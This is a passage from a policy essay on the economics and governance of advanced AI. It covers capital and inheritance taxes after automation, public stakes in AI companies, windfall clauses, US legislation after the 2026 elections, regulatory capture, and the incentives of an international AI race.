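Taxes on capital are meant to stop fortunes from becoming permanent. For the saver and the spender who both earned 30 percent a year, a yearly tax of about 9.4 percent on the saver's fortune alone would keep the gap between them from widening, if their habits stayed the same. With returns of 10 percent, about 3.7 percent would be enough. A wealth tax rate that works in today's economy could therefore be far too low after full automation.

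Trammell and Patel think a high, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They admit that such a tax would slow growth more than it does today, because growth in an automated economy would come largely from saving. They particularly favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they meant to spend but died before using, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing people's capital while they are alive.

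A tax on land and other natural resources would avoid the damage to growth, since nobody can produce less land in response. But these resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, so taxing them would leave most large fortunes intact. Governments could also require people to spend a minimum share of their wealth, as American foundations must. This would prevent the wealth of the most determined savers from outgrowing everyone else's.

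Some of this, such as redistribution, can wait. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become politically easier after automation if democracy lasts, because the economy will no longer depend on rewarding hard work and because voters see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. In the choice between acting and waiting, r would be high for a country that could still tax its rich.

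The difficulty is that the rich can move their investments. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. He leaves his existing machines where they are but makes all his new investments in the other country. With a return of 5 percent, the low-tax country has twice as much of his capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. With a return of 100 percent, this takes about seven months.

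To tax capital that can move abroad, governments would have to agree on a common tax and punish countries that undercut it. They can pressure tax havens today because those havens have small economies. After full automation, a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Acting late would then work much worse than acting early, so agreeing on how to tax mobile capital is more urgent than setting high rates. Such an agreement would be useful even without another transition, because companies and investors already move profits to avoid tax.

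### Public funds and windfall clauses

A government could also own part of the AI companies. Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on the largest companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes plans to pay dividends to the public and fund housing and other needs. The government would receive voting shares and equal representation on each company's board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*.

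OpenAI has suggested something much smaller. *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy* cites a Financial Times report that the company proposed a 5 percent stake for the federal government, worth about $43 billion at its valuation then. The shares would go into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil revenue. The stake would be worth roughly $126 to each of about 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4 percent annually, each person would get about $5 a year. Half of Anthropic, at a company valuation of $1.5 trillion, would be worth about $2,200 a person and pay $88 a year.

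These sums look trivial, but a public stake would grow with the companies. If Anthropic became a hundred times as valuable, the same half would pay each American $8,800 a year. The fund would thus pay most in the future that people worry about, as insurance should. It would fail as insurance if AI instead made other owners rich, such as those of land, energy or robot factories. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, reports Senator Mike Rounds's objection that a better company might come along after the government had tied itself to one or two. Owning a small share of every large company would reduce this risk.

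Courts might strike down a transfer of stock. A congressional report warned that the Sanders bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The dispute would probably be over whether the bill imposes a tax or seizes property, which the Constitution requires the government to compensate.

Public ownership also brings a conflict of interest. Senator Angus King asks whether a government would pass a regulation that hurt the profits of a company it partly owned. If the government's shares came with votes and board seats, whoever ran the government would also gain influence over every leading AI company at once. Sanders wants those votes so that the public can block harmful decisions, but a president could also use them to get the companies' help in staying in power. Shares without votes, like the ones Amazon and Google hold in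 Anthropic, would give the public the income without adding to the government's control.

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. For example, the company might owe half of all profits above a threshold of 1 percent of world output, which is about $1 trillion a year today. Anthropic's entire revenue is running at about $67 billion a year, so it would owe nothing for now. A company gives up little by signing while such profits are unlikely and nobody knows who will earn them, but a company already earning them would have a strong reason to refuse.

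A clause committing an AI company to share very large profits has to be a binding contract, unlike the pledges of Anthropic's founders, and someone must have the right to sue to enforce it. Even then, it would work only if courts could collect from a company whose profits exceed most countries' output. The clause would distribute income but not control over AI, and it would cost the company nothing if AI never produced such profits.

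### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Trump can still veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone votes, Democrats will need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster.

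Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The new version would require audits and disclosure when AI helps build new models with little human involvement, which is directly relevant to the claim of acceleration. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The Trump administration wants federal rules to replace state laws, while many Democrats and some Republicans want states to keep their own.

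The parties agree on some points. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and leaders of both support tighter limits on chip exports to China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

The proposals for sharing wealth are further from becoming law. Senator Mark Warner has suggested a more modest fund that would use revenue connected with AI data centres to retrain workers for new jobs. Retraining is the right remedy if AI resembles earlier technologies, but it would be of little use if machines end up doing nearly all the work.

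### Rules that protect the leaders

Regulation could strengthen the companies it is supposed to restrain. If a safety audit cost $50 million, Anthropic could pay for it with less than seven hours' revenue, but a start-up might have to spend everything it had. The FRONTIER Act would partly deal with this by linking a developer's obligations to its revenue and resources.

Large companies may also help write the rules. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading companies to discuss how the government should regulate the most advanced models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the result. They can't easily object to or prepare for rules they haven't seen.

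A slowdown has the same problem, because it tends to preserve the existing order. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that an unrestrained race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. Trump was also suspicious, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. Industry leaders do sometimes favour rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves.

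The rules may still be necessary, since a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public. But the companies' stake in the rules does affect who should write and enforce them. If only the leading companies negotiated a limit on the pace of development, their agreement would be hard to tell from a cartel, even if every participant was sincere.

A more drastic remedy is for a government to centralise AI by merging the leading projects into one. This would end the race between them and make the work easier to guard, but it would also leave one organisation with all of the country's best AI and no domestic rival able to check it. Someone who fears accidents more than coups could reasonably prefer centralisation, but it would be very hard to undo.

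### The dangers of believing that AI is final

Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". A leader who believes this has a strong reason to race. Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent but adds a 5 percent risk of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, racing is worth 0.95 × 60 = 57 on average and holding back is worth 50, so the country should race.

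If the loser still gets 80, because it shares in the benefits or can recover later, racing is worth 87.4 and holding back is worth 90. On these assumptions, holding back is better than racing whenever losing is worth more than about 58. Believing that AI is the last major transition makes losing look worse, and so makes a dangerous race look more reasonable.

If both countries race, their chances return to 50 percent each. Even if the added risk is still only 5 percent in total, each can now expect 47.5, which is less than if both had held back. An agreement to share the gains from AI, whoever develops it first, could therefore make the race safer. Forethought similarly argues that if leaders understood how much there would be to share, they might care more about avoiding disaster and less about getting a slightly larger part.

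A president could use the same belief to justify emergency powers at home, arguing that elections, courts and ordinary legislation are too slow for a decision that humanity will make only once. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes the milder complaint that political institutions move slowly, comparing them to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. Legislatures are slow, but a leader who suspended them to manage the arrival of AI might never have to restore them, because the AI could replace the people whose cooperation he would otherwise need.

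The case for early action therefore favours safeguards that can be reversed. Companies can dismiss evaluators who turn out to be unnecessary, and a later legislature can repeal a reporting rule or let a temporary pause expire. But a single national AI project, or an emergency power with no end date, may create a group strong enough to prevent its own removal. In the calculation at the start, c includes only the money wasted on a mistaken safeguard. For measures like these, it should also include the risk of permanent control.
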